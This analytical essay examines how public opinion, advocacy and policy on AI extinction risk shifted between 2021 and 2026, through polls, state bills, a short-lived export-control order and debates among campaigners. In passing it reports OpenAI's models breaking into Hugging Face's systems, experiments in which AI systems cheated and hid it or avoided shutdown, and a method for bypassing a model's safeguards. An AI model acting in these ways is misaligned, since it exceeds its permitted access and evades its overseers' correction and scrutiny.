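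Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are now before the same UN forum that failed to ban land mines. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other powers blocked negotiations on a binding treaty in November 2026. Campaigners count 98 states that support such a treaty or are open to one. That is about half of all states, well over Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold, but being open to negotiations commits a government to very little. Under a compromise, experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding.

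Supporters of a ban could leave the forum, as Canada did in 1996. That worked for land mines partly because many armies had already begun to doubt they needed mines. The United States and Russia have shown no such doubt about autonomous weapons, and a treaty without them would mostly bind countries that were less likely to build the weapons.

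## Has policy followed the change in what can be said about AI danger?

Policy has only partly followed. Between 2023 and late 2026, American politicians began to say openly that AI might escape human control, and one senator promised a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. But Congress passed no law to deal with that danger. Most of the binding rules come from the European Union and a few American states. The federal government's most forceful act, a June 2026 order that led Anthropic to take two models offline, lasted 18 days.

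Under the social-norms account, people should first become freer to talk about the danger, then revise their beliefs about what others accept, and policy should change only after that. But an incident could move opinion and policy together, or officials could act before the public has noticed anything. The opinion column in the table below gives the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI.

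| Period | Capabilities and incidents | Prominent statements | Opinion | Binding policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November 2022) | Scattered warnings from scientists and executives | 38% (December 2022) | EU proposes its AI Act (April 2021) |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March) | Pause letter (March); extinction statement (May) | 52% (August) | President Biden orders developers to report on their most powerful models (October) |
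| 2024 | First "reasoning" models (September) | Debate over California's SB 1047 | 51% (August) | EU AI Act enters into force (August); California's governor vetoes SB 1047 (September) |
| 2025 | China's DeepSeek nearly matches American models (January); parents sue OpenAI over a teenager's suicide (August) | Call to ban superintelligence (October) | 50% (June) | President Trump revokes Biden's order (January); California's SB 53 (September); New York's RAISE Act (December) |
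| January–June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | | | Export-control order on both models, withdrawn on 30 June |
| July–November 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face's systems | Jacob Coxon's resignation (September); Trump on "joint guardrails" with China (November) | | No new federal law; the White House accord (September) is voluntary |

### From a six-month pause to a ban

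In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. It also asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (quoted by Brookings). That May, several hundred well-known figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

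*The Overton Window widens*, a post from spring 2023, tried to reassure readers who feared they would look strange if they talked about AI overpowering humanity. It collected warnings that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the leaders of AI companies had already given, along with one from Stephen Hawking in 2014. Politicians were further behind. A commenter who replied with examples of worried lawmakers knew of none in the United States who had discussed existential risk.

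Campaigners have since asked for more. In October 2025 more than 2,000 people signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

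In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) called this the first AI warning to become truly mainstream. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads its work on making models behave as intended, publicly agreed that people at the company believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

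Statements like these can win support for regulation even from people who don't believe them. The computer scientist Cal Newport considers superintelligence a fairy tale. But when Anthropic employees implied that they would risk a catastrophe to pursue it, Newport called this "my last straw" and began to advocate intervention. He had come to distrust the companies but still didn't share their fear. In a poll, he would support regulation but express doubt about extinction.

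Other statements are weaker evidence of a shift than they look. On 24 November 2026 Mitt Romney, a former Republican senator, complained that the country had "rushed AI along without regulating safeguards" while selling China the chips it needed, according to *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* (Adams, 2026). But Romney had already joined three other senators in proposing federal oversight of extreme AI risks in April 2024, when he was in office. He also no longer has to worry about re-election, so his remarks are weak evidence of what a sitting Republican can safely say.

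Max Tegmark's account bears more directly on sitting politicians. Just after taking part in a briefing for senators of both parties, the physicist, who leads the Future of Life Institute, said that concern was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He has campaigned for this for years, so he has a reason to see progress, but in 2023 it would have been hard to imagine Bannon and Sanders appearing at the same conference on AI risk.

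### Worry, support and salience

Polls on AI can measure how worried people are, how much they support rules, or how important they consider the issue, and these three haven't changed together. Pollsters need to ask the same question more than once to measure change.

Pew Research Center (2025), Gallup and the nonprofit Fathom have polled people in the United States about AI. Fathom's figures appear in Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever* (2025). A list of polls kept by the research group AI Impacts includes two older ones from GovAI, which asked whether AI "requires careful management".

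| Question | Results |
|---|---|
| AI requires careful management (GovAI) | 83% (2018), 91% (published February 2023) |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) |
| Concerned about AI (Fathom) | 30% (2024), 33% (2025) |
| AI does more harm than good, Americans aged 18–29 (Gallup) | 30% (2023), 27% (2024), 36% (2025), 47% (2026) |

Nearly everyone GovAI surveyed already wanted AI managed carefully before the pause letter, so the letter can't have created that support. Agreeing with GovAI's statement doesn't commit anyone to a particular law, but more specific proposals were also popular early. *The Overton Window widens* cites a poll in which 55 per cent of Americans favoured a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Tegmark was still asking for an "FDA for AI" in September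 2026.

Poll results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. A YouGov poll in spring 2023 found that 69 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause in AI development. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar question to 2,444 adults that April, only about half were in favour. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found strong support for regulation, but the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, commissioned it, and the report describes the public's knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep".

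Worry rose sharply once, by 14 percentage points on Pew's measure between December 2022 and August 2023, when people were first using ChatGPT and the two famous statements appeared. The poll can't separate those causes. Americans did not become more worried on this measure over the next two years, even though AI got much better and the warnings continued. Fathom's three-point rise is close to what sampling error alone could produce.

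Opinion seems to have moved again since then, at least among the young. Gallup's figure for adults under 30 rose by 20 points in two years. Among all adults in 2026, 9 per cent thought AI did more good than harm, and 52 per cent thought it did equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports growing nervousness abroad, although most people in most countries still think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

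Salience is harder to track, because nobody seems to have asked the same good question throughout. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, respondents to a poll described by GZERO Media (2026) put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Salience may have risen a lot, but the second poll covered at least 15 countries, including India, Brazil and Nigeria, and used a different question, so the two polls can't show how large any rise was.

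Internet searches are a rough measure of public interest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a very low level in May 2023, when the extinction statement came out. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British government's AI summit. They rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT.

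### Did fear of losing control fall by half?

Some campaigners have repeated a claim that the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. If that were right, the public would have become much less worried while elites became more worried, which would count against the view that the warnings worked.

Seismic's own publications don't support the claim. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic Foundation's announcement of its survey, gives 67 per cent only as the share of parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. In the paper by Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60 per cent across various polls. The survey they describe took place in a single month, so it could not have measured a two-year fall by itself. The earlier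 figure would have to come from another survey, probably with a different question.

The paper does say that some polls suggest a decline in concern about AI's harms while others show specific worries growing. These findings are easier to reconcile than the supposed halving. People who dislike AI because of jobs, data centres or chatbots that befriend children will push up Gallup's figure, but they may not be more worried about losing control of AI. For the public as a whole, the evidence points to a jump in concern in early 2023 and then a plateau until at least mid-2025. Dislike of AI grew after that, especially among young adults, but there is no good evidence that fear of extinction did.

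### One governor, two bills

California's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. Legislators passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024, over opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

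Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks. Pew's national measure of concern had barely moved between August 2024 and June 2025, so a shift in public opinion is a poor explanation for his change of mind. Unlike the bill he had vetoed, SB 53 had no audit or shutdown requirements and no new liability for catastrophes, which gave companies much less reason to fight it. An expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto had also recommended transparency rules.

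The comparison favours the explanation from interests, but not conclusively, because national polls could have missed a shift among Californians. The contrast version of the Overton window might also explain part of the outcome. The same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both bills, so opponents could have seen the second as a concession. But Newsom had already said what kinds of rules he objected to, and he might have signed a bill like SB 53 in 2024 if one had reached him.

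### A ban on state laws

Companies that dislike state rules can also ask Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no if she had. Governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups objected once the ban became news. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

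This roughly fits Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, since the industry did well while few people were watching and lost once more people paid attention. It is much weaker evidence that senators had come to fear superintelligence. Many wanted to defend their states' powers, or laws that protect children and musicians from fake videos and recordings.

The near-unanimous vote against overriding state AI laws did not put the idea outside the Overton window for the White House. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration later released a national framework that urges Congress to override state AI safety laws, according to Nam's *An AI threat looms, and we are not prepared*.

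### Eighteen days in June

The clearest case of officials acting first is the order against Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied worldwide, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

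Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's order as an unprecedented use of export-control law. The department withdrew it on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records.

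No visible public demand or known disaster explains the order. The Hugging Face break-in did not become widely known until July. The government also kept the text to itself at first, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out, so people could learn little from the order about what others now considered acceptable. An administration that had resisted safety rules since taking office in January 2025 briefly imposed, on national security grounds, one of the strictest restrictions any AI company had faced.

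The order's short life may support the social-norms account's claim about which policies last, or officials may have decided that the flaw was minor or that their legal case was weak. The principle wasn't obviously unacceptable even to Anthropic, the company subject to the order, which said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

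### After Hugging Face

The July incident reached people who had previously ignored AI safety. Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*, wrote that it had blown the Overton window "right open", but warned that the opening after ChatGPT hadn't lasted. In the replies, one person said the incident was the first AI development their mother had heard of. Another said Reddit users hated data centres but treated anyone who believed in the incident as a shill for AI companies' marketing. People who already distrusted the industry could therefore dismiss reports that a model was dangerous as a way of advertising how powerful it was.

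Two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, put forward an AI Kill Switch Act. In September, as Coxon's warning spread, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. President Trump replied that AI would do "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*). Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) quotes Trump complaining about "negative forces" who were raising things "that won't happen". On 14 September he said the country already had the guardrails it needed and called the concerns part of a "sick conspiracy", according to *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*.

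Fifteen days later the White House reached its accord with six technology companies. In November Trump said he had agreed to "joint guardrails" with China but didn't say what they were. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, though he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

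This is a remarkable change in what heads of government say, and it followed both an incident and a series of blunt statements from people inside the companies. We can't tell from the order of events which mattered more. Congressional elections were also approaching, and Obama had just urged Democrats to campaign on AI, so Trump had a reason to look responsive. A voluntary accord let him answer the criticism without giving any official the power to stop a model.

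### Opinion, incidents or officials first?

The European Union's AI Act doesn't fit the predicted order well. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, mainly to regulate uses such as hiring software and facial recognition. Officials had already decided to legislate by the time the public argument about dangerous AI led legislators to add duties for the most capable general-purpose models during the later negotiations.

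Biden's executive order of October 2023 fits better. He signed it five months after the extinction statement, just after public concern had jumped, and it required developers to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, although public concern had hardly fallen. The order seems to have been inside the Democratic Party's window but outside the Republican Party's, much like Michigan's right-to-work law with the parties reversed.

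Laws on chatbots look more like responses to incidents. In October 2025, less than two months after Raine's parents sued OpenAI, California passed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. But as with oil spills, a draft already existed. The bill had been in the legislature since January, after the death of a 14-year-old in Florida.

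Some officials had also changed their minds before any of this became urgent. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). Between the two surveys, Republican officials moved to majority support for government regulation of AI. They could have been following voters, reacting to the technology themselves, or both.

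National security officials were also worried before the incidents of summer 2026. In a survey that closed before then, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 per cent of national security leaders thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. If leaders were already this concerned and policy hadn't changed, a lack of worry among officials was not the main obstacle. They may have feared China more, or underestimated how worried their colleagues were.

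### Better AI or blunter advocates?

People who lobby on AI safety disagree about why Washington became more receptive. In 2025 Nate Soares urged advocates to state their fears plainly to politicians. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. One critic replied that the Overton window in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable. The critic thought officials had become more open to the arguments and more willing to admit that they sympathised.

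Soares accepted that AI capabilities had some effect but thought the critic exaggerated it. He had started meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and they were receptive enough that he proposed writing a book for the public. He agreed that the conversation changed markedly after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, but said elected officials had been surprisingly open before that. He also thought that stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown in experiments, had at least as much effect as general progress. Somebody also had to bring those stories to Congress, and Soares guessed that the bluntest visitors had moved officials the most.

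They disagreed about SB 1047 for the same reason. The critic thought a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass, and could not see which opponents would have switched sides to support it. Soares thought the bill had done the public conversation little good and perhaps real harm. He argued that by asking mainly for safety plans and reports, it implied that the danger was modest and that serious people didn't talk about extinction. He would have preferred a bill that named the threat of extinction, even if that made it somewhat less likely to pass. He also suspected that the fight had turned some Republicans and some leading Democrats against regulation.

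Soares and the critic were both generalising from their own experience of Washington. Soares's evidence has an extra weakness, because staff who agree to meet someone who predicts human extinction are probably more open-minded than those who don't. The weakness in the critic's argument is that people can interpret the same advance in capabilities differently. A model that writes better code could make a senator more afraid of losing control or more afraid of losing to China, and many reacted to DeepSeek in the second way in early 2025.

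Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing offices that advocates visited with similar offices they didn't, before and after a major model release. Suppose the share of receptive offices rises from 20 to 50 per cent among those visited and from 20 to 40 per cent among the rest. News about AI would account for about 20 points of the rise and the visits for at most 10, since advocates tend to choose promising offices. Nobody has published such a comparison.

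The available polling fits neither explanation neatly. AI improved quickly and advocates worked hard from mid-2023 to mid-2025, yet Pew's measure of public worry stayed flat. If people in Washington did become more willing to discuss AI danger in those years, the change would be easier to understand if many staffers had been privately concerned since 2023 and were waiting until it was safe to say so. Either better AI or franker visitors could have led them to speak, and the critic's remark about officials admitting their sympathy is consistent with this.

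### Popular rules and expensive elections

Broad support for regulation hasn't produced federal legislation, and the simplest explanation is that few Americans have voted on it. Let $s$ be the share of voters who favour a rule and $m$ the share who would decide their vote by it, and suppose that both sides care equally. A candidate who backs the rule gains a net share of the vote equal to

$$m(2s - 1)$$

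If 80 per cent of the public favour the rule and 1 per cent vote on the issue, a candidate who backs it gains 0.6 percentage points. If opponents can run advertisements that take away a full point, the candidate loses votes overall. Raising support to 90 per cent increases the gain only to 0.8 points, while tripling the share who vote on the issue increases it to 1.8, which is enough to outweigh the advertisements.

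In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who prefer light regulation. Its first named target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York. Trippenbach and colleagues compare such funds to the cryptocurrency industry's, which they say have been politically successful. A fund like this can also influence politicians it doesn't target, because they can see what happens to those it does.

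Money can't explain everything, since the same industry lost a Senate vote 99 to 1. The industry is also divided, since Anthropic backs a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards. Culpepper would expect such a split to weaken business. But Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the White House accord, and a rule that every large developer would accept probably wouldn't force any of them to stop.

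Growing public concern about AI could change how candidates treat the issue. If AI now worries people more than immigration does, as GZERO's poll suggests, a federal safety law within the next year or two would be less surprising than it would have been in 2024. Such a law would also follow the Hugging Face incident, the companies' own requests and months of campaigning by both parties, so nobody will be able to tell how much a change in norms contributed unless pollsters keep asking the same questions in the meantime.

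## What do AI safety advocates dispute about changing opinion?

AI safety advocates dispute how bluntly to describe the danger, whether to approach lawmakers or the public, and whether to lead with extinction or with harms that people already notice. Part of the dispute is about what works, and experiments could help settle that part. The rest is mainly about whether it is honest for a campaigner who fears extinction to talk about something else because audiences like it better.

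### Speaking without embarrassment

Nate Soares thinks many advocates undermine their own case by sounding ashamed of it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he argues that listeners readily pick up social cues, so a speaker who treats the fear of extinction as shameful leads them to dismiss it. In the social-norms account, listeners take the speaker's manner as evidence of what other people accept.

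Soares describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest remark anyone made was that AI might help Iranians learn to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

He also cites the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded his institute. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one didn't have time. Some members of Congress praised it in private, but none would do so in public. Those members may have been hiding real agreement, as people do in Kuran's model, or just being polite to an author. Soares accepts that his evidence is filtered in some ways.

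One commenter agreed that advocates shouldn't sound ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener has never considered it, because the listener may wonder whether the speaker takes them for an idiot. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to condescend or fake certainty. He wanted them to start from the simplest point, that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

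Another objection was that the dinner story shows which fears officials share, but little about how to voice them. This seems right, because the official spoke frankly after hearing only timid remarks.

Soares also dislikes the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because the stakes are so high. He thinks it does damage when the speaker believes the danger is large. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) defends the logic behind the argument, which is that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. This rule can be sound for managing risk and still be a bad way to open a conversation, since people hear many such appeals and learn to tune them out.

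Soares had urged the drafters of SB 1047 to follow the same advice and name extinction. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares pointed instead to politicians such as Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the existing companies. To Soares, these arguments showed that the politicians saw the issue as an ordinary fight over a young industry.

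But a senator could have said the same things while fully understanding the extinction argument and not believing it. Soares concedes that the evidence fitted both his view and his friend's. California's milder SB 53 later passed, which supports the friend's view of what legislators and governors will accept. Its passage doesn't settle Soares's main concern, which was what people learn about the danger from a bill.

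### Telling lawmakers, one office at a time

Gabriel Alfour, who designed the lobbying plan of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that nobody has ever presented the case for extinction risk to most lawmakers, so they haven't rejected it. He thinks the hard parts are getting their attention, informing them and finding something each of them can do, while persuasion is the easiest step because lawmakers already want to stay alive. Alfour says AI policy experts wrongly warned him that superintelligence was too far outside the Overton window for politicians.

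ControlAI has reached many politicians. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 British parliamentarians had signed its statement by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. The statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. In Canada, Ishual (2026) reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* having briefed over 135 lawmakers for ControlAI since July 2025, and more than 40 parliamentarians now support a similar statement. By March 2026, ControlAI had also briefed more than 90 American congressional offices (ControlAI, 2026).

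Emails from the public were much less effective than meetings with lawmakers. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* credits these with winning five to ten supporters, or at best one for every thousand emails. Selection probably explains part of the gap, because a lawmaker who agrees to a meeting about superintelligence is more likely to be sympathetic than one who receives an email.

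A sceptic objected that neither briefings nor signatures show that any lawmaker's priorities have changed. When 35 members of the House of Commons had signed, the sceptic looked up five of them at random and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. That same winter, 33 members had backed a parliamentary motion about the harms of chatbots, so perhaps a few dozen will sign almost anything critical of AI. Alfour's side replied that he was only rebutting the claim that politicians couldn't hear the argument. He is right on that narrow point, since dozens of politicians were willing to sign.

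Some lawmakers have since gone further than the statement. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that ControlAI aimed to raise awareness first and then make the case for a prohibition. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, is leading the push (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). By September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in both Britain and the United States (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the British bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Backing a specific ban is riskier than signing a general statement, so it is better evidence of commitment, though it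 doesn't show that the briefings caused that commitment.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, offers a better way to keep score. It ranks policymakers on four levels:

- aware that serious people see a problem
- convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe
- actively pushing for safety
- pushing for it even at some political cost

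By the essay's count, 40 members of Congress (about 7 per cent) have publicly discussed either loss of control or AI that matches humans in all areas. Only about three have reached the top level.

The CeSIA essay agrees with Alfour that most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about the danger, but it doubts that one conversation would do much. It cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 of a standard deviation. At that size, if we picked at random one person who had the conversation and one who hadn't, the first would be more supportive only about 52 per cent of the time. If ministers are no easier to persuade than householders, ControlAI would need to go back to the same ministers many times, preferably after other people had told them the same thing.

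### A mass movement, or a moral stigma

Holly Elmore, who founded the protest group PauseAI US, thinks insiders give up on the public because they forget how quickly opinion can change. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls that almost none of the older people around her supported gay marriage in 2000, though many of them would now say they had always been on the right side. She argues that people remember how their opinions compared with everyone else's, for example that they were "more progressive" than average, rather than the opinions themselves, and then apply that comparison to today's standards.

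Her idea makes a precise prediction. Let $m$ be the prevailing view at a given time and $d$ the distance by which a person stands ahead of it. Then

$$\text{actual past view} = m_{\text{then}} + d, \qquad \text{remembered past view} = m_{\text{now}} + d$$

so the error in memory equals the whole shift in the norm. If average support rises from 3 to 7 on a ten-point scale, someone who was one point ahead held a 4 but remembers an 8. Earlier research supports the general pattern. The political scientist Gregory Markus (1986) compared what Americans had told interviewers in 1973 with what they remembered in 1982, and found that their memories were closer to their current opinions.

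Elmore wrote in June 2026 that AI was going through the same change. Three years earlier, experts in Berkeley had told her that a pause was nearly impossible and that extinction was too weird for a mass movement. Since then, she pointed out, Mitt Romney had called extinction from AI an urgent national priority, and the White House had used export controls to shut down Anthropic's leading model. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks had also shared an article saying that companies should stop immediately if their leaders' warnings were true, and added "Yes".

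These signs are mixed. Romney had left office, and the government withdrew its order after 18 days. Sacks endorsed a conditional statement that someone who thinks the warnings are insincere could also endorse. Forgetting can also mislead campaigners in the other direction, because people forget the causes that never became popular.

Turnout is another difficulty for a mass movement. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Elmore as saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

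The commentator Anton Leicht doesn't want a mass movement. He thinks the field's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could lose both. A coalition that took up everyone's complaints about AI might also stop making demands about extinction risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. Both could be right, since a coalition might win a law that does nothing about superintelligence.

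The risk of violence complicates the dispute over political organising. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of warnings about the climate haven't led to comparable attacks on oil executives. Leicht worries that reasonable groups will share the blame for what others do.

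The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in a 2023 essay that a different kind of public pressure, a moral backlash, could slow AI development faster than formal regulation. If people came to see building ever more powerful AI as shameful, engineers would avoid the work, and investors and suppliers would be reluctant to support it. The stigma could also spread to other countries without a treaty.

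Google's staff showed in 2018 that moral objections inside a company can change its plans. But stigma might also drive away the researchers most likely to object. Suppose 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers worry about extinction, and 15 of them leave along with five colleagues. The worried share of the staff falls from 20 per cent to about 6. Miller's proposal therefore works best if the people who leave are hard to replace, and worst if the laboratory can hire 20 people who don't share the worry.

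### Closing the window by accident

The forum author Levin thinks the image of a window has misled AI safety advocates. A radical proposal can make its supporters and their allies look unreasonable, and so leave fewer policies open for discussion. The image makes this risk easy to miss, because trying to open a real window almost never closes it.

Levin reasons that busy officials can't study every proposal, so they rely heavily on signs of credibility and consensus. An official who hears one outlandish idea from the AI safety side may take its later ideas less seriously. Levin's impression is that the more effective groups in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later.

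Levin asked for systematic evidence on either side. One respondent said it probably doesn't exist, so everyone should be quite unsure, but gave three reasons to favour pushing the window: anchoring is well replicated, radicals can raise support for moderates, and lawmakers may be hiding sympathies that they would express if someone made a bold proposal. The first two reasons are weaker than they sound, because the anchoring experiments concern numerical estimates and the radical-flank experiments give conflicting results. The third is more promising, but it supports finding out what lawmakers privately think before making the bold proposal.

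Others backed Levin. One pointed out that radical proposals can mobilise opponents who would otherwise have stayed quiet. Another thought Yudkowsky had "poisoned the well" with his public remarks about attacking data centres. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike to enforce a ban.

Yet that same article drew in John Sherman, a Baltimore television producer who had known nothing about AI and now runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public. Sherman's career also illustrates Levin's worry. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. Examples like these show that blunt talk can both attract people and repel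 them, but not which effect is larger.

### Jobs and children first

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk to the public about harms to everyday life. They think extinction is a poor subject because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. In their five-country survey, 57 per cent of respondents were worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships.

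They then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each question showed four messages, and respondents chose the one that would do most to make them act and the one that would do least. A simple score for a message is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as best} - \text{times chosen as worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children scored almost as high and were the most consistent. Messages about extinction had the lowest average, ranking last or second-last of the six themes in most groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

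This is good evidence about which messages Americans prefer, but it can't show whether any of them works. One of the six themes had to rank last, even if all six would persuade people to act. Respondents also only said what they thought would persuade them. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the risk to those jobs as a political issue, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

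In a British experiment in March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100. Job loss scored 58, even though it is the harm people tend to raise first. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, perhaps because it showed how a catastrophe could happen.

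Critics often make another complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, or saw none.

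The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

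These results are compatible with those of Trippenbach and colleagues, because a message can fail to mobilise people without making them care less about other issues. Leading with extinction may therefore waste a campaign's time, but it probably doesn't turn the public against rules on bias or job losses.

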